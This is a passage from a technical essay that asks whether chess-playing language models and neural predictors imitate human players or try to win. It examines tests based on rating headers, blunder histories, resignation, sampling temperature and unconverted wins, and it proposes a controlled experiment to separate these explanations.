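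The method could have detected a large effect. Raising the temperature from 0, where the model always takes its most probable continuation, to 0.8 lowered the model's rating from 1742 to 1519. The altered header had no effect of that size. Acher concluded that there is "no magic prompt or PGN headers". His results support this for the two headers he tried, but both described world-class players.

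Carlini's header stated even higher ratings. The model plays about a thousand points below any of these ratings. If it is an imitator, then in both of Acher's conditions it may have been imitating a grandmaster it was too weak to match, and would then have played as well as it could each time.

Badanin made fourteen copies of his chess model and trained each one further on the games of one famous player. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but the strength of all fourteen stayed within 40 Elo points of the original model's. Since training on thousands of a grandmaster's games didn't bring the model to grandmaster strength, stating a high rating in the game header is unlikely to do so. In Acher's tests, GPT-4 played at a rating of about 1370 even though its instructions called it a top international grandmaster.

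A low rating would be a better test than a high one because a model can always play below its limit. *ChessGPT* (2023) partly tested this with a language model trained on chess games, books and forum posts, which is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT. The prompts gave both players' ratings in a header, in one case 1781 for the model and 781 for its opponent, and told the model to take them into account. The paper reports that its models had only limited sensitivity to the ratings.

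The evidence for this is weak because the paper relies on a lack of noticeable differences between two versions of ChessGPT across rating bands. In the 1700 to 2000 band, for example, both scored 52.0. But both versions could respond to the rating and still score the same as each other in every band. Measuring sensitivity to the rating requires comparing the same model's play in the same positions under different stated ratings.

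The positions must stay the same when the stated rating changes, because strong players' games differ from weak players' games in other ways. Leela Chess Zero receives no ratings, yet in tests by Tang and colleagues its top choice matched about 40% of the moves of players rated up to 1600 and about 48% of the moves of players rated above 2000. If a language model does better in games whose headers name stronger players, the positions and earlier moves may be the cause, unless the experimenter has swapped the headers.

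The more recent *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) compared six prompts for a language model playing chess. The model did best when prompts described it as a grandmaster and restricted it to a list of legal moves. Other prompts described a world-class engine or put Carlsen's name in a header. None of the six described a weak player, so the comparison can't show whether the model would play worse if given a low rating.

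### A training set without weak players

Whether stating a low rating can weaken a model's play depends on the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, reports that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. A model trained only on such games has no examples of how a player rated 1000 moves. If the header says 1000, even a very good imitator might continue like an 1800 player, because that is the weakest play in its training data. It might also extrapolate to weaker play from the difference between 1800 and 2400, or its play might become erratic.

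The ratings may also have been missing from those records. OpenAI's researchers followed the format of the pretraining data when they turned chess puzzles into prompts, and the two examples they printed contain only moves, with no header. If the selected games looked like this, GPT-4 could have learned how ratings relate to play only from other text.

The paper does not mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it is unclear whether the same filter applied. This model's training data may have included fuller records. In a few of Acher's games, the model failed because it started to write a clock reading in the format that online chess sites use in their PGN files. Files with clock readings normally have headers too, so the model probably had some chance to learn how play varies with rating.

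The filter would also affect how to interpret Carlini's puzzle experiment, in which absurd histories weakened the model's play by the equivalent of about 230 rating points. That would take a model rated about 1750 down to around 1500. If its training games included no players that weak, it would be hard to explain the drop by imitation alone, and confusion would become a more likely cause. This argument is rough because the ratings come from different scales and the training data may also have included weaker games from ordinary web pages.

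### What it means if nothing changes

If a language model plays the same way whether the game header gives ratings of 1000 or 2500, it may be trying to win, or it may be imitating players without having learned to use ratings. The result counts against imitation only if there is evidence that the model can use the header. That evidence could come from its training data, or from the model predicting real players' moves better when given their true ratings.

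The header may also lose influence as a game goes on. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example with made-up strong and weak players, the header makes it 95% probable that the player is weak. That probability falls to 87% after ten moves without a blunder, and to 20% after forty. A test that adds a low rating to a long, well-played game could therefore find almost no change in play, even if the model is a perfect imitator.

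Acher compared headers at temperature 0, so probability shifts too small to change the top move would not have shown up either.

Small samples are another problem. *LLM Chess* played 30 games per setting. With so few games, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 25 percentage points between two settings when scores are near 50%. Reliably detecting a difference of 100 Elo points would take about 200 games per header.

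Changes to a prompt can also alter the results for reasons unrelated to skill. In *LLM Chess*, removing the tool for listing legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's result from 61.7% to 36.7% and raised o4-mini's from 73.3% to 86.7%. Some of this may be chance, but an experimenter who adds a rating line to a prompt should compare its effect with that of a line of similar length unrelated to strength, such as a different date.

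If a language model does play worse when given a low rating, it may be imitating weak players or just following an instruction to play badly. A chat model told to play like a beginner might work out good moves and then choose bad ones, and its blunders might not resemble those of real beginners. Jiao and colleagues cite research on simulated students in which language models that were supposed to act as novices kept reasoning like experts. Researchers could check whether a model is imitating players by measuring how well its moves match those of real players at the stated rating, as they already do for Maia.

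## What happens when the game is already won or lost?

Play in a won or lost game is hard to interpret, because a model that is trying to win has no reason to prefer one move over another if every move keeps the win or every move loses against good play. Some programs trained purely to win play aimlessly in such positions. Resignation is better evidence of imitation, since a model that is trying to win gains nothing by resigning. In about one game in nine, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced something that looks like resignation.

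### When every move loses

In a lost position, every legal move loses against an opponent who never errs. Minimax search therefore gives them all the same value, so a win-seeker, which picks the move with the best expected result, has no reason to prefer one unless it expects the opponent to make mistakes.

Suppose White is losing and has two moves to choose from. After the first, Black wins with almost any reply. After the second, Black has to find three *only-moves* in a row, where an only-move is the single move that keeps the win. If Black finds each one with probability 0.6, Black finds all three with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, so White saves the game about 78% of the time. Minimax still rates the two moves as equal. Against a stronger opponent who finds each only-move with probability 0.95, the second move saves the game only 14% of the time, which is still better than the first.

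When every move loses, chess engines usually choose the line that delays mate longest. This is an extra convention, and it can be a poor way to save a game. An opponent who has twenty easy moves to find is less likely to go wrong than one who faces a trap, even if the trap leads to mate in four when it fails.

A model that defends weakly in a lost position may still be trying to win, because it may be choosing moves as if the opponent were perfect. Setting traps doesn't show that a model is trying to win, since a model that imitates players would copy their traps too.

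### Writing "1-0" instead of a move

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct sometimes ended lost games by writing the result when it should have written a move. In 439 games against Stockfish, it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, 49 times this way, and it was playing Black in 48 of those games. Acher had Stockfish evaluate the 48 final positions. White had a forced mate in 19 and a lead of more than 5 (presumably in pawns) in another 25, while 4 were unclear.

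In a game record, the result comes straight after the last move. When Black resigns, the text after White's move is "1-0", so a model that continues records should write this where players usually resigned. Acher regards the output as an accident of text completion, but thinks it reflects an accurate assessment of the position.

A model that is trying to win should never resign, because resigning scores 0 and playing on can't score less. Playing on can score more if the opponent errs, and Acher had weakened the opponent, Stockfish, to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. By the Lichess conversion formula, a player five pawns behind still has about a 14% chance of winning in games between people. The model probably gave up some real chances by resigning, most obviously in the four unclear games.

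However, writing a result may not be a choice in the same sense as picking a move. A model could choose its moves to win and still sometimes end the text early, because it can output any text. Asking for a second completion whenever the model wrote "1-0" would have shown how well it defended. Acher considered this but didn't do it because he was unsure whether he would then be assessing the model or a corrected version of it.

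### A header that gives away the result

Both headers that Acher used gave the result as "1-0", so whenever the model played Black, its input already showed that it would lose. An imitator that relies on the header should end such a game sooner and might also choose worse moves for Black, since players usually make more mistakes in games they lose.

The header seems to have affected how the model ended games. Acher's list of illegal outputs contains no "0-1", the notation for a win by Black. Yet the model played White in about 70% of its games and scored only 32% against Stockfish, so it must have reached many lost positions as White. If it gave up lost games regardless of the header, it should have conceded some of these too. In ordinary records the result at the end matches the one in the header, so a good predictor is unlikely to write "0-1" under a header that gives "1-0".

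Carlini's header gave the result as a draw, and he saw no invalid moves in at least a few thousand. In Acher's games, the model wrote "1-0" about once every 470 moves. At that rate, it would write "1-0" about six times in three thousand moves. This also suggests that the result given in the header matters, but Carlini and Acher used different opponents, and Carlini doesn't say whether he would have counted a result as an invalid move.

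Acher's estimates of the model's rating depend on its colour and on how he treats the illegal moves:

| | As White | As Black |
|---|---|---|
| Only games without illegal moves | 1725 | 1809 |
| Illegal moves count as losses | 1715 | 1671 |

The first row overstates the model's strength as Black because it leaves out games with illegal moves. Those include the games in which the model wrote "1-0", and it was losing nearly all of them. The second row is fairer, and there the model is 44 points weaker as Black. Black is at a slight disadvantage anyway because it moves second. Acher also had at most 172 games with the model as Black, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

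A model that took the stated result fully into account should have shown a bigger gap. In the games that Di Fatta and colleagues studied, winners and losers differed in skill by about 200 points on the study's rating scale. The comparison is rough, because the players in that study were rated around 2400 and Acher's opponents may have differed between the colours. Still, the header seems to have affected when the model stopped more than how well it played.

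### Models that learn when people resign

A good imitator should also predict when players resign. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) included resignation among the moves their model Allie can make. They trained Allie on 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. Its input begins with the players' ratings and the time control and, unlike Acher's headers, doesn't reveal the result.

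Allie also predicts the result of the game, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The researchers counted a resignation if Allie gave resigning a higher probability than any legal move and predicted a result below −0.9. On games it had not seen in training, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned, and in 0.1% of the positions where the human played on. With about 70 moves per game, counting both sides, that 0.1% amounts to one premature resignation in roughly fourteen games.

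If draws are impossible, a predicted result of −0.9 means a 5% chance of winning. So Allie can resign while it still has a small but real chance of winning, as people do. This makes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's behaviour look more like imitation, since Allie, a known imitator, resigns in much the same circumstances.

Even if gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct judges accurately who is winning, that isn't evidence that it was trying to win. Allie predicts results about as accurately as Stockfish's evaluations do, but its basic version picks moves by how likely a human is to play them. When Zhang and colleagues added a search that uses the predicted results, Allie's performance against players rated about 2500 rose from 2136 to 2528, while the share of human moves it matched hardly changed. The basic version had therefore made little use of its predictions when choosing moves.

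Allie's play in won games is harder to judge. Some people who played it complained that it blundered late in the game, yet its predictions of human moves become more accurate as games go on, especially in the last few turns. Both can be true, because most late moves may be obvious while a single mistake can still throw away a win. The players also knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their impressions.

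Resignations could make an imitator worse at finishing games. When a strong player resigns, the record stops before the winner has completed the win. A predictor trained on such records has fewer examples of how strong players finish won games, which it must do whenever its opponent doesn't resign.

### Failing to finish a won game

A program that picks moves by their chance of winning can also fail to finish off a won game. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* learned to predict Stockfish's winning probability for each legal move, and they play the move with the highest predicted probability. They are close to win-seekers by design, because the values they learned don't depend on which move a human played. But in overwhelmingly winning positions they sometimes played almost at random, and could end up drawing or even losing.

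The training values cause this. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but the researchers converted every forced mate to a winning probability of 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in twenty got the same value. The networks also sort probabilities into 128 bins of equal width. The top bin runs from about 99.2% to 100%, which by the Lichess formula covers every evaluation above about +1,300 centipawns.

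In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest network could have forced mate in three moves. It instead chose a check that led to mate in five, which had the same value. The delay is harmless if the player follows through, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may start a different plan on the next turn. The winning probability stays near 100% after each delay, so it gives the network no basis for choosing a faster mate.

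The delays are risky. If each aimless move had a 1% chance of spoiling the win, fifty of them would spoil it about 40% of the time. The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, so it can draw by accident.

The researchers fixed both faults with rules outside the model. If a move would repeat the position for the third time, they set its winning probability to 50%. If the five best moves all had predicted values above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, they played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

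The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. One explanation in the paper is that people resign when hopelessly behind, whereas programs play on and force the network to finish the game. The paper also mentions that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

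Users of Leela Chess Zero have made similar complaints about its endgames. In the forum discussion *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one participant replied that winning sooner doesn't matter under the rules of chess, and that Leela would learn to mate faster if a win in 80 moves scored more than a win in 100. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, another user said it doesn't matter whether the engine mates in 10 moves or 30, as long as it plays the line correctly.

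An imitator has less of this problem because it copies people, many of whom like to finish a won game quickly. Acher's games between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and a random mover lasted 14 moves on average when the model made no illegal move. A quick finish is therefore poor evidence of win-seeking. The share of won positions that a model converts is more relevant, but we can't calculate it from Karvonen's scores for Chess-GPT because he had Stockfish decide the games unfinished at turn 90.

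### Go programs far ahead or far behind

This kind of slackness is easier to measure in Go, because a game ends with a score in points. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. DeepMind's AlphaGo and the programs modelled on it learned from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead, often win by a small margin, and play badly in handicap games. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) also attributes AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to the win-or-lose reward.

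Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a formula that shows why. They write the probability of winning with x bonus points as

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead in points and β is larger when that estimate is more certain. Take β = 0.3 as an example. In a level game, a move that wastes one point lowers the winning probability from 50% to 42.6%. With a lead of 20 points, the same waste lowers it from 99.75% to 99.67%. The curve is equally flat for a player who is 20 points behind, so there too the program can barely distinguish good moves from bad ones.

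Baudiš (2011) described the problem five years before AlphaGo, for programs that use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates a move's value by sampling many possible continuations. He found that these programs tend to play unreasonably when one side has an extreme advantage, because the useful signal is small compared with the noise. With 1,000 sampled continuations, chance alone typically shifts an estimate near 99.7% by about 0.16 percentage points, twice the effect of the wasted point in the example.

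A program can also lose games this way. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes handicap games in which Black's lead in points shrinks steadily while its winning probability stays above 90%. The probability collapses when the lead is gone.

A program rewarded only for the size of its score might risk a nearly certain half-point win for a small chance of an enormous one. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a smaller reward that rises with the margin. Before each search, it centres the smaller reward on the score it currently expects, so that an extra point still matters when the result is hardly in doubt.

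Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, evaluates moves as if the game were closer than it is, so it overestimates its chances when it is behind. It could then recover from severe disadvantages against weaker opponents on a small 9×9 board. A program that maximises its estimated winning probability may therefore recover from fewer losing positions than one that uses a distorted estimate. If a predictor plays aimlessly when it is far behind, that is not on its own a sign of imitation.

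### Playing to win a piece down

Games at *odds* show how a competent player tries to win from a lost position. The stronger side starts without one or more pieces and would normally be certain to lose against perfect play. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes early attempts with the project's ordinary networks and a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The quality of play fell quickly as the handicap grew. It was worst when bishops were missing, because the network seemed to play as if they were still on the board. Unfamiliar positions can therefore also weaken the play of a network trained to win, separately from any indifference between losing moves.

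The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the training games came from matches between Leela, playing a knight down, and an engine that emulates strong human play. The resulting network played an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, starting each game without a knight, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Marcogio9 reports that the best earlier result in official matches at that handicap was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon over three matches.

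In the December 2025 forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman reports that the specially trained networks were much stronger than Leela with Contempt alone. Another developer explains in the thread that the same side always has fewer pieces during training. The network thus learns to play well for that side and to predict human moves for the other. The search, which is trying to win, can then use those predictions to look for positions where a person is likely to go wrong, as in the example with three only-moves.

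Even so, the search tends to return to indifference, because when it examines a trick more deeply, it finds the refuting reply and drops the trick. The developers reduced this problem by fixing the opponent's predicted move probabilities during part of the search, so that the simulated opponent doesn't get stronger as the calculation continues. The rest of the search assumes good replies, to avoid blunders. One of the developers says the search still eventually stops trying for tricks.

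Leela's best practical moves can be bad by ordinary standards. A Lichess blog post shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this worsens its position. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably exploit the retreat, but against people it often helps later, because exchanges help the side with an extra piece. An experimenter who graded Leela's moves with Stockfish would count the retreat as a mistake and might conclude that Leela was not playing to win.

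## When do the tests mislead?

The tests can mislead in both directions. An imitator can play better than any of the players it learned from, or keep up its level after blunders and under a low rating. A model that tries to win can do worse after a bad history without copying anybody. These are the likeliest mistakes:

| Result | Tempting conclusion | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The model outplays the players in its training data | It tries to win | It always plays the most popular move, which cancels out individual mistakes |
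| It plays equally well after blunders or under a low rating | It tries to win | Its training data contain no weak players |
| It chooses worse moves after the opponent blunders | It imitates | It sets traps for a weak opponent |
| It plays badly after a strange history | It imitates | The history confuses it |
| It loses more games after its own side's blunders | It imitates | It has a worse position and can't save it |

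### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models had 50 million parameters, like the larger Chess-GPT, and learned from Lichess records without ratings. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had rated those levels by playing them against Maia on Lichess, so the caps and the models' ratings are on roughly the same scale.

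The researchers varied the temperature τ. If the network gives a move probability p, the program picks it with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), so at temperature 1 it picks each move with exactly the probability the network gives it.

The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model with a cap of 1500 never exceeded its cap.

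Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time, even though it isn't trying to win.

The vote fails if the players share a mistake. Suppose they still find the best move 40% of the time, but fall for one tempting mistake 45% of the time and spread the other 15% evenly over three more. The mistake is now the most probable move. This is how often the program finds the best move in each case:

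| Temperature | Six scattered mistakes | One popular mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Different players make some of the same blunders. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. In those positions, Maia would presumably have made the same blunder. But the paper also reports that each version of Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from, and it compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players.

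To see where the gain comes from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-cap model had played at low temperature against Stockfish level 1. For every move, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate each move's winning chances. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to about 40%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. In some positions, the winning chance rose by more than 5 percentage points, which fits the idea that the vote helps mostly by avoiding occasional blunders. The average gain of about two points per move also adds up over a game, since the games averaged 38 moves.

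### Why one model failed

The researchers attribute the 1500-cap model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, in which case the vote removes the mistakes. They suspect that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way.

In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players' choices varied most in the 1000-cap data and least in the 1500-cap data, as the explanation requires. But nearly all these positions come from openings and endgames, and the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of rating, because both change with the cap.

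The size of the network could be the cause instead. Two models with different caps both ended up near 1500, so perhaps networks of this size don't get much higher with this training. Training on equally strong but more varied games would help decide between these explanations.

### The temperature comparison for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher measured a rating of 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. These ratings include games with illegal moves, which account for some of the drop. Acher saw no big difference in the number of illegal moves, but he had only about 100 games at 0.8 and well over 300 at 0, so the share of games with illegal moves rose from about 12% to 29%. Without those games, the rating still fell from 1789 to 1573, so the legal moves must have got worse too.

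The comparison confirms that changing the rule for picking moves can change a predictor's rating by more than 200 points, even when the network stays the same. Anyone who tests two models at different temperatures could mistake the resulting rating gap for a difference in what the models are doing.

A rating of 1742 doesn't confirm that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outplays the people it learned from, because OpenAI hasn't said who they were. If its training games were limited to players rated 1800 or higher, as GPT-4's were, it would probably be weaker than all of them. The drop in its rating when a program sometimes plays its second or third choice isn't evidence of imitation either, because a network trained to win would also get weaker.

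The chess model Allie allows a cleaner comparison because its makers, a different Zhang and colleagues, stated a rating. They tested two versions against people rated about 2500, both with a stated rating of about 2500. The version that sampled at temperature 1 performed at 2136, and the version that always played the most probable move performed at 2260. Always playing the most probable move therefore added about 120 points, but Allie still fell about 240 points short of the players it was meant to match. Strong players often find their moves by calculating, and choosing the most probable move doesn't help when the network gives the calculated move little probability.

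### Would sampling at temperature 1 expose the vote?

If a model outplays its sources at temperature 0 but drops to their level at temperature 1, the likely reason is that temperature 0 selects the most common move, in effect taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 a perfect imitator can't beat the best player in its data, because its expected result in each position is the average of the players' results.

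The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have produced every position. Real players specialise. Imagine two players, one of whom finds the best move 60% of the time in open positions and 30% in closed ones, while the other has the opposite strengths. Each spends 90% of the time in the kind of position that suits them. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 then finds the best move in

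0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57

of positions of either kind. If half the test positions are open and half closed, each player averages only 0.45. The imitator beats both of them without a vote, because in each kind of position it mostly copies the specialist.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. Their paper is the main follow-up to *Transcendence*, but it uses invented facts about fictional people and places instead of chess. In their test of voting, each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20%, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

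They also asked questions that required combining two facts, where no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% of these correctly, against 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. So a model trained on what people wrote can sometimes answer questions that none of them could, though in this experiment that was much harder than voting.

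For chess, it helps to compare the model with specialists in one kind of position at a time. In the example above, the imitator's 0.57 is below the specialist's 0.60. If a model sampled at temperature 1 clearly beat the specialists in their own openings, neither voting nor selection would explain that result. The model might still have combined what several players knew, as in the questions with two facts.

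Further training can also make the temperature check unreliable. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses models that train on their own most common answer to a question. With 32 sampled answers per round, an answer that starts with a probability of at least 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of remaining the favourite through ten rounds, even if it is wrong. The analysis covers training on one question at a time, and the paper is about models that process images and text. But if a chess predictor had been trained in a similar way, its predictions would already lean towards the most popular move, and sampling at temperature 1 would no longer reproduce the variety of human play.

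### Which players does the model predict best?

A committee and a stronger player can have the same rating and still choose different moves. Maia 1100 plays better than 1100-rated players, yet Anderson and colleagues found that it best predicts the moves of players rated around 1100. Someone who looked only at its game results would overestimate the level of the players it imitates. Checking how often it matches players' moves at each rating level would correct the mistake.

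Engines that try to win don't show such a peak at a low rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that weakened versions of Stockfish predict human moves better the stronger the human is. Even for most weak players, the strongest version predicts better than the weakened ones. Leela's accuracy was roughly the same for players of all levels in that study, though Tang and colleagues later measured a rise among strong players. If an unknown model matches 1200-rated players best while playing at 1500, it is probably an imitator.

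Comparing a predictor's accuracy across skill levels works less well as a test if the predictor learned from players of every level and has to infer the level from the game. It may predict each group about equally well, so a tester would have to look at the kinds of mistakes it makes in each group's games.

### A predictor with no weak players to copy

An imitator trained only on strong players' games, such as those that pass the 1800 filter, has no weak play to copy. If its data contain a single skill level, the imitator's formula gives that level all the weight, whatever the history and the header contain. A perfect imitator of strong players would therefore pass the history and rating tests even though it only imitates.

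A real network could still perform worse on the unfamiliar input, but the drop may be small. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* learned to copy Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. Before training, the researchers removed every position that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with these unseen combinations of pieces, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It fully solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

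In positions that weren't puzzles, the match fell from 56.3% in ordinary positions to about 30% in unfamiliar ones. A tester who used only puzzles could miss this drop and conclude that strangeness hardly affects the network. A puzzle has one move that clearly stands out, while other positions may offer several good moves that are hard to rank. The network also receives no move history, so these results can't show how it would respond to a record full of blunders, only how it handles strange positions.

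One could detect an imitator of this kind by testing whether it repeats its teacher's mistakes. Stockfish had only 50 milliseconds per legal move when it chose the training moves, so it must have got some positions wrong that a longer search gets right. If, in new positions of this sort, the network ranks the short search's mistake above both the correct move and other mistakes that look equally attractive, it is copying its teacher. For a model trained on masters' games, one could use positions in which masters tend to make the same mistake.

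### When a win-seeker seems to imitate

A win-seeker may change its moves because it has judged its opponent. Suppose the soundest move gives an expected score of 0.60 against anyone. A trap gives 0.85 if the opponent falls for it and 0.35 otherwise. Against an opponent who falls for it 20% of the time, the trap is worth 0.45, so the win-seeker plays the sound move. If the opponent has blundered repeatedly and now seems 70% likely to fall for it, the trap is worth

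0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70

and the win-seeker sets it. Stockfish, which assumes the best reply, would grade the trap as a drop from 0.60 to 0.35. That is a blunder by most definitions, and it comes right after a series of blunders by the opponent, as it would if the model had begun to copy a weak player.

The results against that opponent distinguish the win-seeker from an imitator of weak players. The win-seeker's moves get worse by Stockfish's standard, but it scores better than it would with sound moves. The imitator would make mistakes that gain nothing, such as leaving a piece to be taken.

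Random moves can confuse a model as well as make the players look weak, and confusion makes even a win-seeker play worse. Real games between beginners also show weak play, but they are familiar to any model trained on a broad sample of online games. If such a model plays badly after random moves but normally after the opening of a beginners' game, confusion is the better explanation. For a model trained only on strong players' games, the beginners' game is also unfamiliar, so the comparison doesn't help.

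The last mistake is to treat the effect of a bad position as worse play by the model. Suppose a model normally scores 70% against some opponent, and the tester adds blunders for its side until it is 300 centipawns behind. By the Lichess conversion, a player that far behind is expected to score 25% against an equal opponent. Adding the two effects on the Elo scale gives an expected score of about 44%, so the model could lose 26 percentage points without playing any worse. Random moves for both sides avoid most of this problem, since they favour each side about equally often.

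Grading the moves instead of the results removes some of the error, but a win-seeker may still be bad at defending. It may never have learned how, or it may rate all losing moves equally. To check this, the tester could give the model equally bad positions from games in which its side had played well until one subtle mistake. An imitator should defend like a strong player there, because its side's earlier moves look like a strong player's. A win-seeker that can't defend should do as badly as it did after the blunders.

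## What experiment would separate the explanations?

An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving a predictor the same chess position many times and changing only the evidence about the players. The experimenter would independently vary whether the earlier moves contain blunders, which side blundered, and the rating given in the input. Earlier studies varied these one at a time, and Karvonen's random openings also changed the position. Nobody seems to have published the combined experiment.

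### Blunders that leave the position unchanged

Carlini's puzzle experiment held the position fixed, but both sides played absurd moves in the games he constructed. Making only one side blunder is harder, because in a game that starts and ends level, both sides must make equally large mistakes.

The experimenter can still choose how obvious the mistakes are. Suppose the opponent makes four errors of a kind that strong players also make, each lowering its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The model's side then loses this advantage by leaving a piece to be taken. The position is level again, but only the model's side looks weak. Swapping the two sides' mistakes makes the opponent look weak instead.

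Maia-2 can serve as a check, because it gives every move a probability at each rating. For each side, the experimenter adds up

evidence of weakness = Σ log [ P(move | 1100) / P(move | 1900) ]

A sum of 3 means that the moves are about 20 times as likely from a player rated 1100 as from one rated 1900. The side meant to look weak should have a sum of this size, and the other side should have a sum near zero.

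A simpler way to create blunders by both sides is to insert a detour into a real game. White's queen moves to a square where a pawn can take it, Black brings out a knight instead of taking it, and then both pieces move back. In the control version, the queen moves to a safe square and all the other moves stay the same. The two records have the same length, end in the same position and differ in one written move. Both contain the odd back-and-forth moves, so those are unlikely to explain a difference in the model's play.

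Maia-3 receives only the last seven positions, so the blunders must fall within those seven for the same test to work on it. The detour is short enough to fit.

### The conditions

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Obvious blunders in the history | by neither side, the model's side, the opponent, both |
| Stated rating of the model's side | 1100, 1500, 1900 |
| Winning chance of the model's side | 25%, 50%, 75% |

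This gives 36 conditions. The opponent's stated rating stays at 1500. The lost and won positions are about 300 centipawns from equal by the Lichess conversion, where bad moves still change the winning chance noticeably.

Some of the positions should be ones where strong players usually go wrong, since these help to distinguish a conditional win-seeker from an imitator.

In most of the experiment, the model only has to choose one move per position. It should also play some positions out against an opponent that makes mistakes, because a trap works only if the opponent falls for it. Maia at a fixed rating is a better opponent for this than a weakened Stockfish, because its mistakes are more like a human's. *Mixture of Masters* explains that Stockfish at a low skill level still looks far ahead but picks worse moves at random, so it might avoid a difficult trap and then give away a piece for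 no reason.

### What to measure

The main measure is the average loss of winning probability per move. Unlike a count of best moves, it distinguishes small mistakes from serious ones. Jiao and colleagues used it alongside best-move accuracy when they retrained Maia-2's final layer. On their selected positions, the average loss fell from 15 percentage points to 2.6, and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%.

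The experimenter should let the model make illegal moves and record the legal-move rate separately, because blocking illegal moves would hide one sign of confusion. A board probe would show whether the model still tracks the pieces, and a skill probe would show whether it represents the players as weaker. The experimenter should test both probes on games with inserted blunders and refit them after any further training, which can change how the network stores information.

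Three kinds of system provide comparisons:

- Stockfish at full strength should play equally well after every history, so any difference in its results shows how noisy the grading is.
- Maia-3 at several stated ratings shows how large an effect to expect from an imitator. Monroe and colleagues resampled its training games so that all skill levels were equally represented, which means it has plenty of weak play to copy.
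- A predictor before and after further training to win shows what happens when the same network gets a different goal in training.

### Predictors trained further to win

Further training to win usually means reinforcement learning. The model tries moves, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded moves more likely.

The most suitable models come from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in Lichess games where the players' average rating ranged from 800 to 3000. They then fine-tuned the networks on puzzles to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The input for each puzzle is a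 sequence of moves from the start of a game, so an experimenter could swap in a different history at every stage.

These rewards are for solving puzzles, which isn't quite the same as winning games. A model could learn to find the one correct move in a tactical position without learning to set traps or defend a lost game. The written continuations also complicate the comparison, since a model might play better just by considering more moves. The experimenter should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the one after reinforcement learning, because both write out continuations.

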